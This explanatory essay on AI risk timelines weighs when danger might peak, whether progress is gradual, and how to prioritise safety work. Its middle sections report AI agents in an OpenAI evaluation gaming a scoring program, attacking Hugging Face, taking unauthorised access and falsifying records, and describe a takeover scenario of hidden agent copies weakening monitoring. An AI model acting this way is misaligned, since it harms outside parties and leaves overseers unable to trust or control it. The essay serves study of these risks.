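Bostrom distinguishes between state risks and step risks. A state risk grows with the time people spend in a dangerous condition. For example, the longer humanity goes without a way to deflect asteroids, the more likely one is to hit. A step risk comes from making a particular change, and people face it once, however long the change takes. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that Ord calls a step risk a transition risk.

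*State vs step risk* describes AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. The article explains that such risks give no general reason to prefer a slower or a faster transition. A slower one helps only if people use the time to make the step safer. If the whole 0.15 in the earlier example is a step risk and extra time brings no extra safety, doubling the window to three years halves the yearly hazard to 5% but leaves the total at 0.15.

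People would probably face both kinds of risk, and a longer window can reduce the step risk while increasing the state risk. Relying on AI to build its own successors is a step, and more time for alignment research could make it safer. But each extra month that powerful AI exists without good safeguards is another chance for someone to steal or misuse it, or for rival countries to go to war over it.

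The best window length depends on how large each risk is. Suppose that doubling the window halves the step risk. The table gives the summed hazard in two invented cases, both starting at 0.15 with an 18-month window.

| Case | 1.5 years | 3 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| State risk of 4% a year, with a step risk of 0.09 at 1.5 years | 0.15 | 0.165 | 0.26 |
| State risk of 1% a year, with a step risk of 0.135 at 1.5 years | 0.15 | 0.098 | 0.094 |

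The safest window lasts about 1.8 years in the first case and 4.5 years in the second. People who worry most about war or theft therefore have reason to want a shorter window than people who worry most about alignment, though nobody has reliable estimates of either risk.

More time may also reduce the step risk by less than the table assumes. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* notes that a slow takeoff would let people experiment with weaker AI before it could cause a global catastrophe, but suggests that researchers might take many small steps without carefully checking the risks of each one. They would probably examine a single obvious leap more closely, as people did before starting large particle colliders.

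Extra time during the window could be more useful than the same amount of time now. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* considers a case for reaching human-level AI early and then moving slowly, and finds it stronger than first expected. One possible reason, which Carlsmith gives, is that a pause during his sweet spot would let people use much better AI for safety work. But he doubts that people can pause only a limited number of times, since early pauses might make later ones easier by giving companies and governments practice. He also thinks people are right to distrust a company that races ahead and promises to stop at the last moment.

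Waiting also leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer, if trustworthy AI would protect them from those dangers. Suppose the other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying civilisation each year. Delaying AI for ten years then adds about one percentage point of risk, so the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the step risk by more than that.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warns that selfish people who value their own survival may take much larger risks than would be good for humanity. As a result, sharing safety techniques could sometimes increase the total risk. For example, if a new technique cut the chance of catastrophe from 60% to 40%, a developer might launch a system they would otherwise have kept switched off.

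## Could the greatest danger come earlier, later or gradually?

Many people who study AI doubt that the danger will peak when AI can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Some think "human level" is the wrong thing to watch, because dangerous abilities will arrive at different times. Others expect serious harm before then, or a slow loss of human influence with no moment of crisis. Still others doubt that any level of ability will bring sudden danger.

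### Is "human level" the wrong marker?

AI can outperform people at a task without having all the skills that people use for it. The first chess programs to beat the world's best players probably had a poorer feel for the game than their opponents, but they could examine far more moves. Go programs that could beat top professionals turned out to have a weakness that intermediate players could exploit. Anyone who had found that weakness before seeing the programs win might have thought they were years away from beating a professional.

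Something similar could happen in AI research. Researchers need good judgement because they can try only a few of their ideas. An AI with worse judgement might do just as well by trying hundreds of ideas and dropping the ones that fail. This would work better for small experiments than for large ones, which use too much computing power to run by the hundred.

Reaching the human level might also not be enough to speed up research greatly. A single AI exactly as good as one researcher would help a company about as much as hiring one more person. Any large speed-up has to come from things AI already does better than people, such as working in thousands of copies or drawing on far more knowledge.

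Becoming a threat may take less ability than doing research. An AI doesn't have to be brilliant to work out that it can't finish a task if someone switches it off. It might mainly lack a memory that lasts between sessions, which developers can add with ordinary software. Once it can carry out cyberattacks by itself, it might have enough influence over the outside world to threaten people.

The argument for a peak in danger relies mainly on AI that can do AI research, because such AI speeds up progress and can pass its faults on to its successors. Proponents could therefore drop the phrase "human level" without losing much, and claim instead that danger is greatest around the time AI takes over most AI research.

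This version holds only if AI becomes able to take control from people at about the same time as it takes over research, and that depends heavily on how much AI speeds up research. Suppose that when AI takes over research, it is still five years away, at the old pace of progress, from being able to take control. If research then runs ten times as fast, the five years shrink to six months and the danger is concentrated. If it runs only twice as fast, the gap is two and a half years. If AI could take control before it could do research, perhaps by hacking, the danger would begin before the speed-up.

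AI is also unlikely to take over research on a single date, because it already seems to speed up research at Anthropic even though it can seldom complete that research alone.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents attacked a company although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access. It didn't apply all the safeguards it uses in its products.

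METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated through an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Many of these agents had impossible tasks. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up. Within hours they had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had got the answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly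 to learn how to fool the scoring program. The program didn't check how agents got their answers, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

The agents took control of some of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Over the following week, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

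Some agents refused to join the attack, writing that it was unethical. One stopped because it had no authority to attack an outside company, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. In about 7% of the transcripts METR checked, an agent had falsified part of the record so that it appeared to run one command while running another. The falsifications METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but METR could have missed better ones.

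Some of the people involved describe the agents' motives in milder terms. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, wrote in a summary that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". These accounts are somewhat reassuring about the agents' motives, but the agents still broke into another company's servers to pass a test.

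The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, looked almost entirely at one week of activity, and left much of the reading to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, though METR says it noted any important redactions.

### Was it early danger or a useful warning?

The incident shows that some dangerous abilities arrived before AI could replace a company's researchers. This is evidence against the view that AI would cause no serious trouble until it reached human level, under any of the usual definitions.

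The incident is weaker evidence that a catastrophe could come early, because the lasting damage was small and existing precautions would probably have limited it. OpenAI already had software that monitors its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but wasn't using it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack computer systems during these tasks.

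People inside OpenAI had seen signs of trouble too. A team noticed an agent using a message board in late May, but the managers who dealt with a related security problem in July didn't realise the board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs or failed to act on them.

People who expect the danger to peak later can see the incident as partly good news, because it gave researchers a real failure to study while AI still couldn't take control. OpenAI, which calls the incident a "warning shot", paused some training and now requires monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in training or tests. But this is reassuring only if the next failure is also visible and limited.

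Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, is much more worried. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she compares the incident with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, when single agents altered tests or opened answer files. Measured from that earlier cheating, she writes, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She is judging by how many agents cooperated, how ambitious and long-term their plans were, and how far they went to hide their cheating.

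Cotra argues that another jump of that size could lead agents to try to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. She expects the leading agents to be capable of this within about six months, by the end of February 2027. The group could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed more of its work to AI agents, the group could gain control of AI development, and eventually of governments and armies that relied on the company's systems. She isn't sure there will be another warning this clear, because later agents might be better at hiding what they do.

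The 50% is an impression, because nobody has a scale for measuring how close an incident came to a takeover. AI research is also central to her scenario, because the hidden agents gain power by shaping their own successors. The scenario therefore supports the view that danger peaks around the automation of AI research, but it suggests that the events leading to disaster could begin while companies still depend on human researchers.

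People could also use AI to do harm on purpose. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon, which would give criminals access to those abilities. Their cyberattacks could cause most of the harm that AI does in the next few years. But people can usually recover from a cyberattack, so these attacks might add little to the risk of a permanent catastrophe.

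### Why power might come later than ability

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives several reasons why AI of around human ability might not gain power quickly. Grace compares a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American today, who can buy drinks from across the world. The American owes almost all of this advantage to other people's knowledge, tools and institutions. An AI as clever as a person would likewise have little power without access to society.

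Even an AI somewhat cleverer than any person would achieve little compared with a large organisation. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

An AI's power would depend on whether people let it hold money, make contracts or take important jobs. If its owners keep what it earns, it can work for years without becoming richer. People also have AI tools, so the gap between an independent AI and a person with good tools may be small. Employers who can't predict what an AI will do also have a reason to give important work to someone else.

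Grace adds that some tasks leave little room for improvement. A perfect player can't beat a competent person at noughts and crosses, and even a superhuman AI probably couldn't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can.

These points apply best to one AI or a few. Grace accepts that many AI systems together might achieve far more, and she guesses that AI will be better than people at coordinating. The behavior of the Hugging Face agents partly supports that guess. They pooled their discoveries and reached results that none could have reached alone, though they got in one another's way. They also took access nobody had given them, so an AI's power doesn't depend only on what people allow.

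Breaking into computers is much easier than running factories and power stations. If AI needs human cooperation for physical work, it might be unable to take lasting control until years after it can do AI research. The danger would then peak later, unless faster research shortened the delay.

### Losing influence without a crisis

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future even if no AI ever tried to take control. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than votes, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

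In the United States, labour receives about 60% of GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does work better and more cheaply, companies that keep their human staff will lose business to those that don't. As wages shrink, companies have less reason to make what people want. Many people might still live comfortably on investments or government payments while having less and less say in what the economy produces. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, leaving them unable to afford necessities.

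States could change in a similar way. Governments that rely on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that relied on taxes from AI companies might behave the same way. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders or side with protesters, and a government would have less reason to fear this if machines did their jobs.

Culture has a comparable safeguard, because ideas have always needed people to spread them. An ideology that destroyed its followers would eventually die out. If AI systems produced and spread most ideas, a harmful ideology could survive without human followers.

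Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. If a government supports everyone who has lost a job, people come to depend on the government just as it stops depending on them.

In this scenario, people would lose influence even if every AI were trustworthy and did exactly what its owner asked, because owners who relied on human workers would fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this. Even a small yearly risk of this kind, if it lasted for decades, could add up to more than a short period of high risk.

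There is little direct evidence that it is happening. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that users might come away with false beliefs, or were handing over moral judgements and personal decisions. The most common severe problem, a risk of seriously false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

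In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is uncertain, but the kinds of users who sent in ratings may have changed. Users also rated these cases more favourably than average, which suggests that customers may not reject AI that weakens their judgement. But someone who lets Claude write their love letters hasn't lost any influence over the government or the economy, so the study provides little evidence about Kulveit's larger claim.

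*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. Dependence on AI isn't enough to show this. Modern cities depend completely on electricity, for example, but people can still change the laws that govern it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance. Their feedback loops all make the problem worse, whereas in real societies people organise against changes they dislike. He also thinks major conflict could start before the technology arrives, because people act on what they expect, just as depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. If he is right, some of the danger could come earlier than is expected either by Kulveit and colleagues or by those who think it will peak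 near human-level AI.

Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and stop the process. They argue that companies made rich by AI would use their money to influence laws and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. But many governments did eventually restrict smoking, which suggests that resistance can be very slow and still succeed, as long as people keep the power to act.

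People who expect the danger to peak around the time AI research is automated can accept much of this and still disagree about the timing. Companies can't replace most office workers until AI can do most office work, and by then AI may also be able to do most AI research. If progress then accelerated out of control, who controls AI might be decided within a few months, before wages or elections had changed much. If progress stayed slow, people could lose influence gradually over decades, but they would also have that time to respond.

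### AI as an ordinary technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change the world greatly but think people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

Their argument depends on how inventions spread. After researchers develop a new method, companies have to turn it into products, early users have to try them, and other people and organisations have to adapt. In slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan describes a big gap between models and products, and notes that testing a model doesn't show whether products based on it are useful. A sudden improvement in a model would therefore affect society only gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor give this conclusion in the subtitle of a May 2025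 post: "There is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts."

They recommend making society more resilient to accidents and misuse of any kind. The lack of large effects on GDP or employment so far fits their view. The Hugging Face incident partly fits it too, because OpenAI could have caught the agents with monitoring it already used elsewhere.

However, slow adoption offers much less protection inside an AI company. The company can use a new model in its own research immediately, without waiting for products or customers. OpenAI never intended to release the main model in the Hugging Face attack. AI could therefore speed up its own development, or escape its developers' control, while most hospitals and banks were still using much older systems. Experiments can still slow research inside a company, but nobody knows by how much.

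Slow adoption would also delay defences. A hospital that takes five years to adopt a new diagnostic tool may take just as long to adopt AI that protects its computers.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that superintelligent AI would bring changes too large for such comparisons. It also suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true, though that would not make the essay wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent, so the dispute is largely about whether AI far beyond human ability is possible at all.

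They are also wary of treating any one model as a test of their view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, they found it strange that readers had become more interested in their essay after GPT-5 disappointed people. By the same reasoning, a strong model wouldn't refute their view. Testing it would take evidence about what happens after AI becomes much more capable.

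### What would tell these views apart?

| View | What would favour it |
|---|---|
| Danger peaks when AI takes over AI research | As one company automates its research, its models improve many times faster and its safety failures quickly become much more serious |
| Dangerous abilities arrive at different times | AI can keep hidden copies of itself running for months while companies still need people for most research |
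| Serious harm comes earlier | AI incidents do far more damage each year while AI still can't do most AI research |
| People lose influence gradually | Labour's share of income falls far below 60%, and governments try to restore people's influence but fail |
| No threshold brings sudden danger | Years after a company automates its research, AI's abilities and the damage it does are still growing only gradually |

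Some evidence would fit more than one of these views. Stable employment in 2027 would be consistent with slow adoption, but also with a peak in danger that begins inside AI companies. A year without serious incidents could mean that safeguards were working or that AI agents had learned to avoid detection.

Researchers could test Cotra's prediction earlier. By March 2027, they could give the leading agents a realistic replica of a company's systems and see whether the agents can keep hidden copies of themselves running there. If the agents failed even with strong encouragement, that would count against her timing. If they succeeded while people still did most AI research, that would show that a dangerous ability had arrived first.

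Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP, its share of major company decisions, and how much money it spends without supervision. Rising figures would show growing dependence on AI. To show a permanent loss of influence, researchers would also need cases in which people tried to take back control of decisions and could not.

The clearest test of whether the danger peaks or AI behaves like an ordinary technology would come in the year or two after one company handed nearly all its AI research to AI. Researchers would need to know how fast the company's unreleased models were improving and how often its safeguards failed. Outsiders could learn this only with the kind of access that Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR, perhaps with fewer redactions.

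## How should people choose what to work on when the date is unknown?

People who want to make advanced AI safer have to choose projects without knowing how much time they have. Some projects help within months and others take a decade. The best project is the one that does the most good on average across all the dates when advanced AI might arrive, which is often not the one that best suits the most likely date.

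### The expected-value rule

A project's expected value is the sum, over arrival dates, of the probability of each date times the good the project does if AI arrives then:

expected value = Σ p(t) · v(t)

Here p(t) is the probability that AI arrives in year t, and v(t) is the good the project does in that case.

Suppose a quick project does 2 units of good no matter when AI arrives, while a slow project does 5 units, but only if AI is more than five years away. If the chance of that is q, the slow project has an expected value of 5q. The two projects tie when 5q = 2, or q = 40%.

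If the chance of late arrival is 45%, AI will probably arrive within five years, but the slow project is still the better choice, because it is worth 2.25 units on average and the quick one is worth 2. Someone who planned only for early arrival, the likelier case, would wrongly choose the quick project.

A single year is an even worse guide. *Broad Timelines*, an essay Toby Ord wrote in March 2026, uses Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast at the time for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. He gave 28% to the current American presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to later ones. Planning only for the most likely term would have meant ignoring 65% of the probability. Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier.

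The rule works only if "arrival" means the point after which a project's results come too late, and that point differs between projects. A project to retrain office workers needs to finish before AI can do most remote work. If the chance of that happening within five years is 20% to 50%, the slow project is worth 2.5 to 4 units, more than the quick one. A project to help people supervise AI researchers needs to finish before AI takes over AI research, which could happen much sooner. If the chance of that happening within five years is 80%, the slow project is worth 1 unit, less than the quick one.

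Unfinished projects can also be worth something. If the slow project did 1 unit of good even when AI came early, it would tie with the quick one at a 25% chance of late arrival instead of 40%.

### Why a community needs a mixture

The example so far has only one person. When many people work on the same thing, each extra person usually adds less than the one before, because the first people take the best opportunities.

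Suppose 100 people divide themselves between quick and slow work, and the good each kind does grows with the square root of the number of people doing it. Quick work does 2√x units of good with x people. If AI comes late, slow work does 5√y units with y people.

| Chance of late arrival | Best division, quick to slow | Value of the best division | Everyone on quick work | Everyone on slow work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
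| 20% | 80 to 20 | 22.4 | 20 | 10 |
| 40% | 50 to 50 | 28.3 | 20 | 20 |
| 60% | 31 to 69 | 36.1 | 20 | 30 |

A mixture of quick and slow work is best in every row, even though each person does only one kind. A newcomer's choice should therefore depend on what everyone else is doing. In the first row, for example, slow work is worth half as much as quick work to someone working alone. But if all 100 people were already doing quick work, the next person would add 0.1 units by joining them and 1 unit by starting on slow work.

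Ord recommends this kind of specialisation in his interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. He thinks people who can achieve something now should carry on, while those with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't give it up just because AI might come first. He compares the problem to living near a volcano when some experts expect an eruption within a year and others expect it in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, but it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, even though they will be finished in time only if it comes late.

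Mixtures are hard to maintain because people dislike looking foolish. Someone who spends years on a project that AI suddenly makes obsolete will regret it, but the choice may still have been right given what they knew. The same is true of someone who prepares for an early arrival that never happens.

### Reasons to favour early arrival

Only people already in the field can prepare for AI that arrives soon. If it arrives in 20 years, many people who haven't yet joined will have had time to help. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a calculation.

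He assumed that nobody knows even roughly how hard it is to make AI safe. On that assumption, each doubling of the total work adds about the same amount to the chance of success. Going from 10 researchers to 20 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so an extra researcher raises that chance about 100 times as much in the smaller group.

Cotton-Barratt compared preparing for roughly human-level general AI within 20 years (S, for soon) with preparing for it 20 to 70 years away (L, for later):

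value of work on S / value of work on L = (p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S)

Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant today's work would be, and r is the total work that people will have done by the time AI arrives. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated the three ratios. Their median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, extra work on early arrival was worth about three times as much as extra work on late arrival, even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

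That model assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work people do later. Cotton-Barratt's second model assumes instead that work attracts more work and the total grows exponentially. If someone raises the total by 1% today, it stays 1% higher than it would have been until AI arrives, however long that takes. The value of extra work then depends on how much people have already done on each problem. The researchers' median answer was that people had done three times as much work on late arrival as on early arrival. Multiplying 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so work on late arrival was worth about one and a half times as much as work on early arrival. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models.

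The inputs were guesses by a handful of people. Estimates of the third ratio alone ranged from 1.4 to 30. The first model gives 0.12 with everyone's lowest answers and 153 with the highest.

Forecasts have also changed since 2015. If the other median estimates stay the same, the first model favours work on early arrival when the probability of early arrival is above about 6%, and the second when it is above 25%. The AI researchers' latest forecast is a 50% chance of machines that can do every task by 2042, about 16 years away, so both models now favour work on what Cotton-Barratt called "soon". But most people now have to choose between preparing for AI in two years and in ten, and his estimates don't cover that choice.

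A reply to *Broad Timelines* gives further reasons to focus on early arrival. Its writer, who put the chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years at 50%, argues that it is easier to plan for a world much like today's, and that the danger is greater if AI comes soon, so there is more of it to remove. The writer adds that work aimed at early arrival usually stays fairly useful if AI comes late, whereas work aimed at late arrival tends to be less useful if AI comes early.

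Some work is an exception because it could do harm if AI came late, and the rule should count that harm as a negative value. A campaign that warned of disaster by 2028 could discredit its supporters if no disaster happened by then. Safety researchers who gave up their principles to please whichever company was ahead might find another company ahead ten years later.

### Reasons to favour late arrival

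Some work becomes much more valuable when people have time to build on it. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord considered when people should do different kinds of work to prevent human extinction and comparable disasters. His main reason to wait was what he called nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what will help. Someone could spend ten years making one kind of AI safe and then learn that a different kind mattered.

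He also gave four reasons to start early:

- A change of direction saves more effort the sooner people make it.
- Training and better organisation pay off for longer.
- New recruits can recruit others.
- Some research has to happen in stages, just as builders have to finish one floor of a skyscraper before they start the next.

Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later, while an hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later. He therefore recommended spending the next ten years mostly on strategy, training and recruitment, and leaving most of the direct research until afterwards.

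That advice relied on a survey of experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. Ord concluded that most of the danger was 25 to 35 years away. If AI takes over AI research in 2027 or 2028, the same reasoning instead supports doing direct research now, because new recruits would have no time to recruit others and researchers can already study systems much like the ones they are worried about.

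If AI is further away, recruiting people still matters a great deal. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) puts the past growth of effective altruism, which includes many people who work on AI safety, at 10% to 25% a year. If each new recruit led to further growth at that rate, one extra recruit today would become 3 to 15 people by 2038, Ord's median date for transformative AI, but only slightly more than one by the end of 2027.

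Ord's experience shows how people can give up slow projects too easily. After he published *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, he thought AI was too close for another book to be worth writing. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. But in *Broad Timelines* he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a new book would keep about 80% of its expected value. Someone who thinks the chance is one in two would halve that value, but a book that would otherwise do ten times as much good as the best quick project would still do five times as much.

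Ord guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for the chance that AI arrives first. His examples include founding a research field, completing a doctorate and rising to a senior position in government. He adds that the world could be very different by 2035, with new governments, other companies in the lead, and perhaps mass unemployment that makes voters want to slow AI. Such changes might allow plans that look hopeless now to succeed, and might cause plans that depend on today's politicians and companies to fail.

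He thinks governments pay far too little attention to early arrival, but people who work on AI safety may be betting on it too heavily. Another reply to his essay disputes the second claim, arguing that too few people are trying to slow AI down and that much research on problems other than alignment assumes there will be time to use the results.

### Researchers, donors and the longer-term future

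Forethought's essay on leverage compares 2027, 2035 and 2045 as dates for the full automation of AI research. It concludes that people with different resources should prepare for different dates.

Experienced researchers and policy specialists who want to prevent an AI takeover probably achieve most by preparing for the earliest date. They can start at once, and if human-level AI arrives in 2027, there will be no time to train anyone else. Donors probably achieve more by preparing for a date around 2035. Nobody could spend tens of billions of dollars well by 2027, because new organisations take time to grow. If AI development is slower, donors might also be able to pay for large numbers of AIs that do research about as well as humans and that people can keep under control.

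The essay also considers how good the future would be without a takeover, since that determines how much avoiding one is worth. Its two authors estimated that such a future would be 30% to 50% more valuable if AI research became fully automated in 2035 than in 2027. They thought a very fast transition would make it easier for a few people to seize power. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

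The essay tentatively recommends that people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, prepare for AI that is more than ten years away. Their work is wasted if AI takes over, and the authors think a takeover is less likely when people have longer to prepare.

The numbers behind these conclusions are weak. The authors admit they might have reached a different ranking had they made their estimates on another day. The advice for donors and researchers depends less on those numbers because it follows mostly from how long it takes to hire and train people.

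These comparisons also leave out how likely each date is. If a researcher could do twice as much good in the 2027 case as in the 2035 case, but thought 2035 was three times as likely, preparing for 2035 would be the better choice.

### A plan for AI in 2027

*What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, January 2025) sets out what AI companies should do if they expect an AI able to replace a top AI researcher by 2027. Marius Hobbhahn works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. His median date for such an AI was 2027, the year in which Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher.

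He made pessimistic assumptions. Safety research would produce no breakthroughs, governments would agree no major treaties, and no company would accept a delay of more than about three months. Under those conditions, he thought companies had to achieve at least two things:

1. They must stop anyone from stealing the model, and stop the model from copying itself elsewhere. Hobbhahn wanted at least the fourth of five security levels that the research organisation RAND has defined.
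2. The first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must not be secretly working against its developers, or they must be able to stop it from succeeding.

If companies achieved both, they could use that AI to do 100 years' worth of human safety research in less than a year, and so make the next AI safe.

Much of the plan depends on being able to read what models write as they reason. Hobbhahn wanted companies to keep this reasoning understandable even if that doubled the cost of ordinary uses and made the riskiest uses five times as expensive. The plan also calls for every company to have a whole team building software to watch models' reasoning and actions for signs of plotting. As a second line of defence, companies would develop safeguards that work even when a model's reasoning doesn't reveal that it is plotting. They would also study when and why models start to plot.

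Hobbhahn gave lower priority to basic research on how models work inside, because he thought it too risky to rely on such research succeeding within two or three years. He suggested that some researchers might do more good by writing 100 project proposals for later AI to carry out than by running experiments themselves.

The Hugging Face attack supports his emphasis on monitoring. He had wanted companies to prioritize monitoring the agents they run internally over ordinary chatbots. Eighteen months later, OpenAI had suitable monitoring software but wasn't using it on the tests its agents escaped from.

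Security is harder to fit into a short plan. Hobbhahn thought companies probably couldn't meet every requirement of RAND's highest security level within two or three years. Some of the security they will need when AI takes over AI research may take years to build. Companies therefore have to start some slow projects now, even if they are preparing only for early arrival.

Hobbhahn called the plan a rough sketch and asked for better ones. He also saw an inconsistency in it, since a company that refuses to delay by more than three months might also refuse to pay extra for readable reasoning. In the comments on *What's the short timeline plan?*, one reader objected that the plan leaves out governments, and suggested showing officials what dangerous AI can do, preparing for emergencies, and deciding in advance what the other companies should do if one gets far ahead. Hobbhahn replied that he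 would like to see such a plan in more detail. Another reader said the plan covers how to contain an AI with bad goals but has little on how to give it good ones. That reader also pointed out that the plan stops at the first safe AI, although other people could soon steal or copy the technology and build an unsafe one.

### What can people leave to later AI?

Some work can wait if AI will soon do research much faster than people. For example, if AI makes researchers ten times as fast, they could do a year of today's research in about five weeks. People working now should therefore prefer tasks that later AI could not do, or could not do in time.

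In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into about a decade once it can replace human researchers, even without runaway self-improvement. People could then have to decide within a few years how to handle new weapons, dictatorships that rely on AI, competition for resources in space, and AI systems that might deserve moral consideration.

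Aligned superintelligence could solve some of these problems, so people can leave some of the work until it exists. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two kinds of work that can't wait. The first is work on problems that arrive before aligned superintelligence does. For example, a new weapon could kill millions of people while AI is still too weak or too untrustworthy to help stop it.

The second kind consists of solutions that are possible only before AGI arrives. They include agreements to share power afterward. Countries may accept these while nobody knows who will be ahead, but the eventual leader would have less reason to sign once it knew its position. MacAskill and Moorhouse also include reforms of slow-moving institutions. AI could draft a new law in minutes, but legislators might still need months to debate it and officials might need years to learn how to apply it.

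They recommend starting now to develop rules for space and for the treatment of AI systems, to improve forecasting, and to teach governments more about technology.

Checking whether the first AI researchers are trustworthy can't wait either, because everything that people leave to AI depends on it.

People can also start research that they don't expect to finish. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that even a very incomplete research plan could help direct later AI. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's judgement about what to study. Slow research could therefore have some value even if AI comes early. How much depends on how well AI can continue work that people have barely begun, and on whether it does so honestly.

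### Is a 1% chance enough to justify urgent work?

Some people argue that research and precautions are urgent even without an accurate forecast. They point out that superintelligence breaks no known law of nature and that recent progress has surprised almost everyone. They conclude that nobody can reasonably put the chance of its arriving within five years below 1%, or be confident that humanity would survive it. They say a 1% chance of something that might kill everyone is enough to justify urgent action.

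Ord calculates that a 1% chance of human extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than in the Second World War. A 1% chance that superintelligence arrives implies a smaller chance of extinction, because its arrival might not kill everyone. If it would do so in one case out of ten, the chance of extinction is 0.1%, or about 8 million expected deaths.

Large stakes are also not enough, because the work has to reduce the risk. Suppose $1 billion of safety research removed a hundredth of that 0.1% risk. It would save 80,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each, which would be very good value. Some sceptics say the research would have no effect, because people can't study the safety of a technology that doesn't exist yet. That objection was stronger when AI agents could do little by themselves. Researchers can now study real agents that break out of tests and falsify records,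 though what they learn may not apply to superintelligence.

Other sceptics reject the 1% itself. They start from a prior, the probability someone gives a claim before looking at the particular evidence. Superintelligence could arrive in any of many decades, or never, so they give any one decade a chance far below 1%. They say the recent evidence shouldn't raise that figure much, because language models lack abilities that superintelligence would need, such as working out which skills they are missing and learning them efficiently. Early excitement about computing also proved premature. In 1843 Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do, and about a century passed before anyone built a general-purpose electronic computer.

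Moderately strong evidence is enough to raise a low prior to 1%. Suppose a sceptic starts with a 0.1% chance of superintelligence within five years. She should move to 1% if she sees evidence about ten times as likely to appear when superintelligence is that close as when it isn't. AI systems that complete week-long software projects and speed up their own development could plausibly be such evidence. To reach 50%, she would need evidence about 1,000 times as likely, and nobody has shown that recent progress provides evidence that strong.

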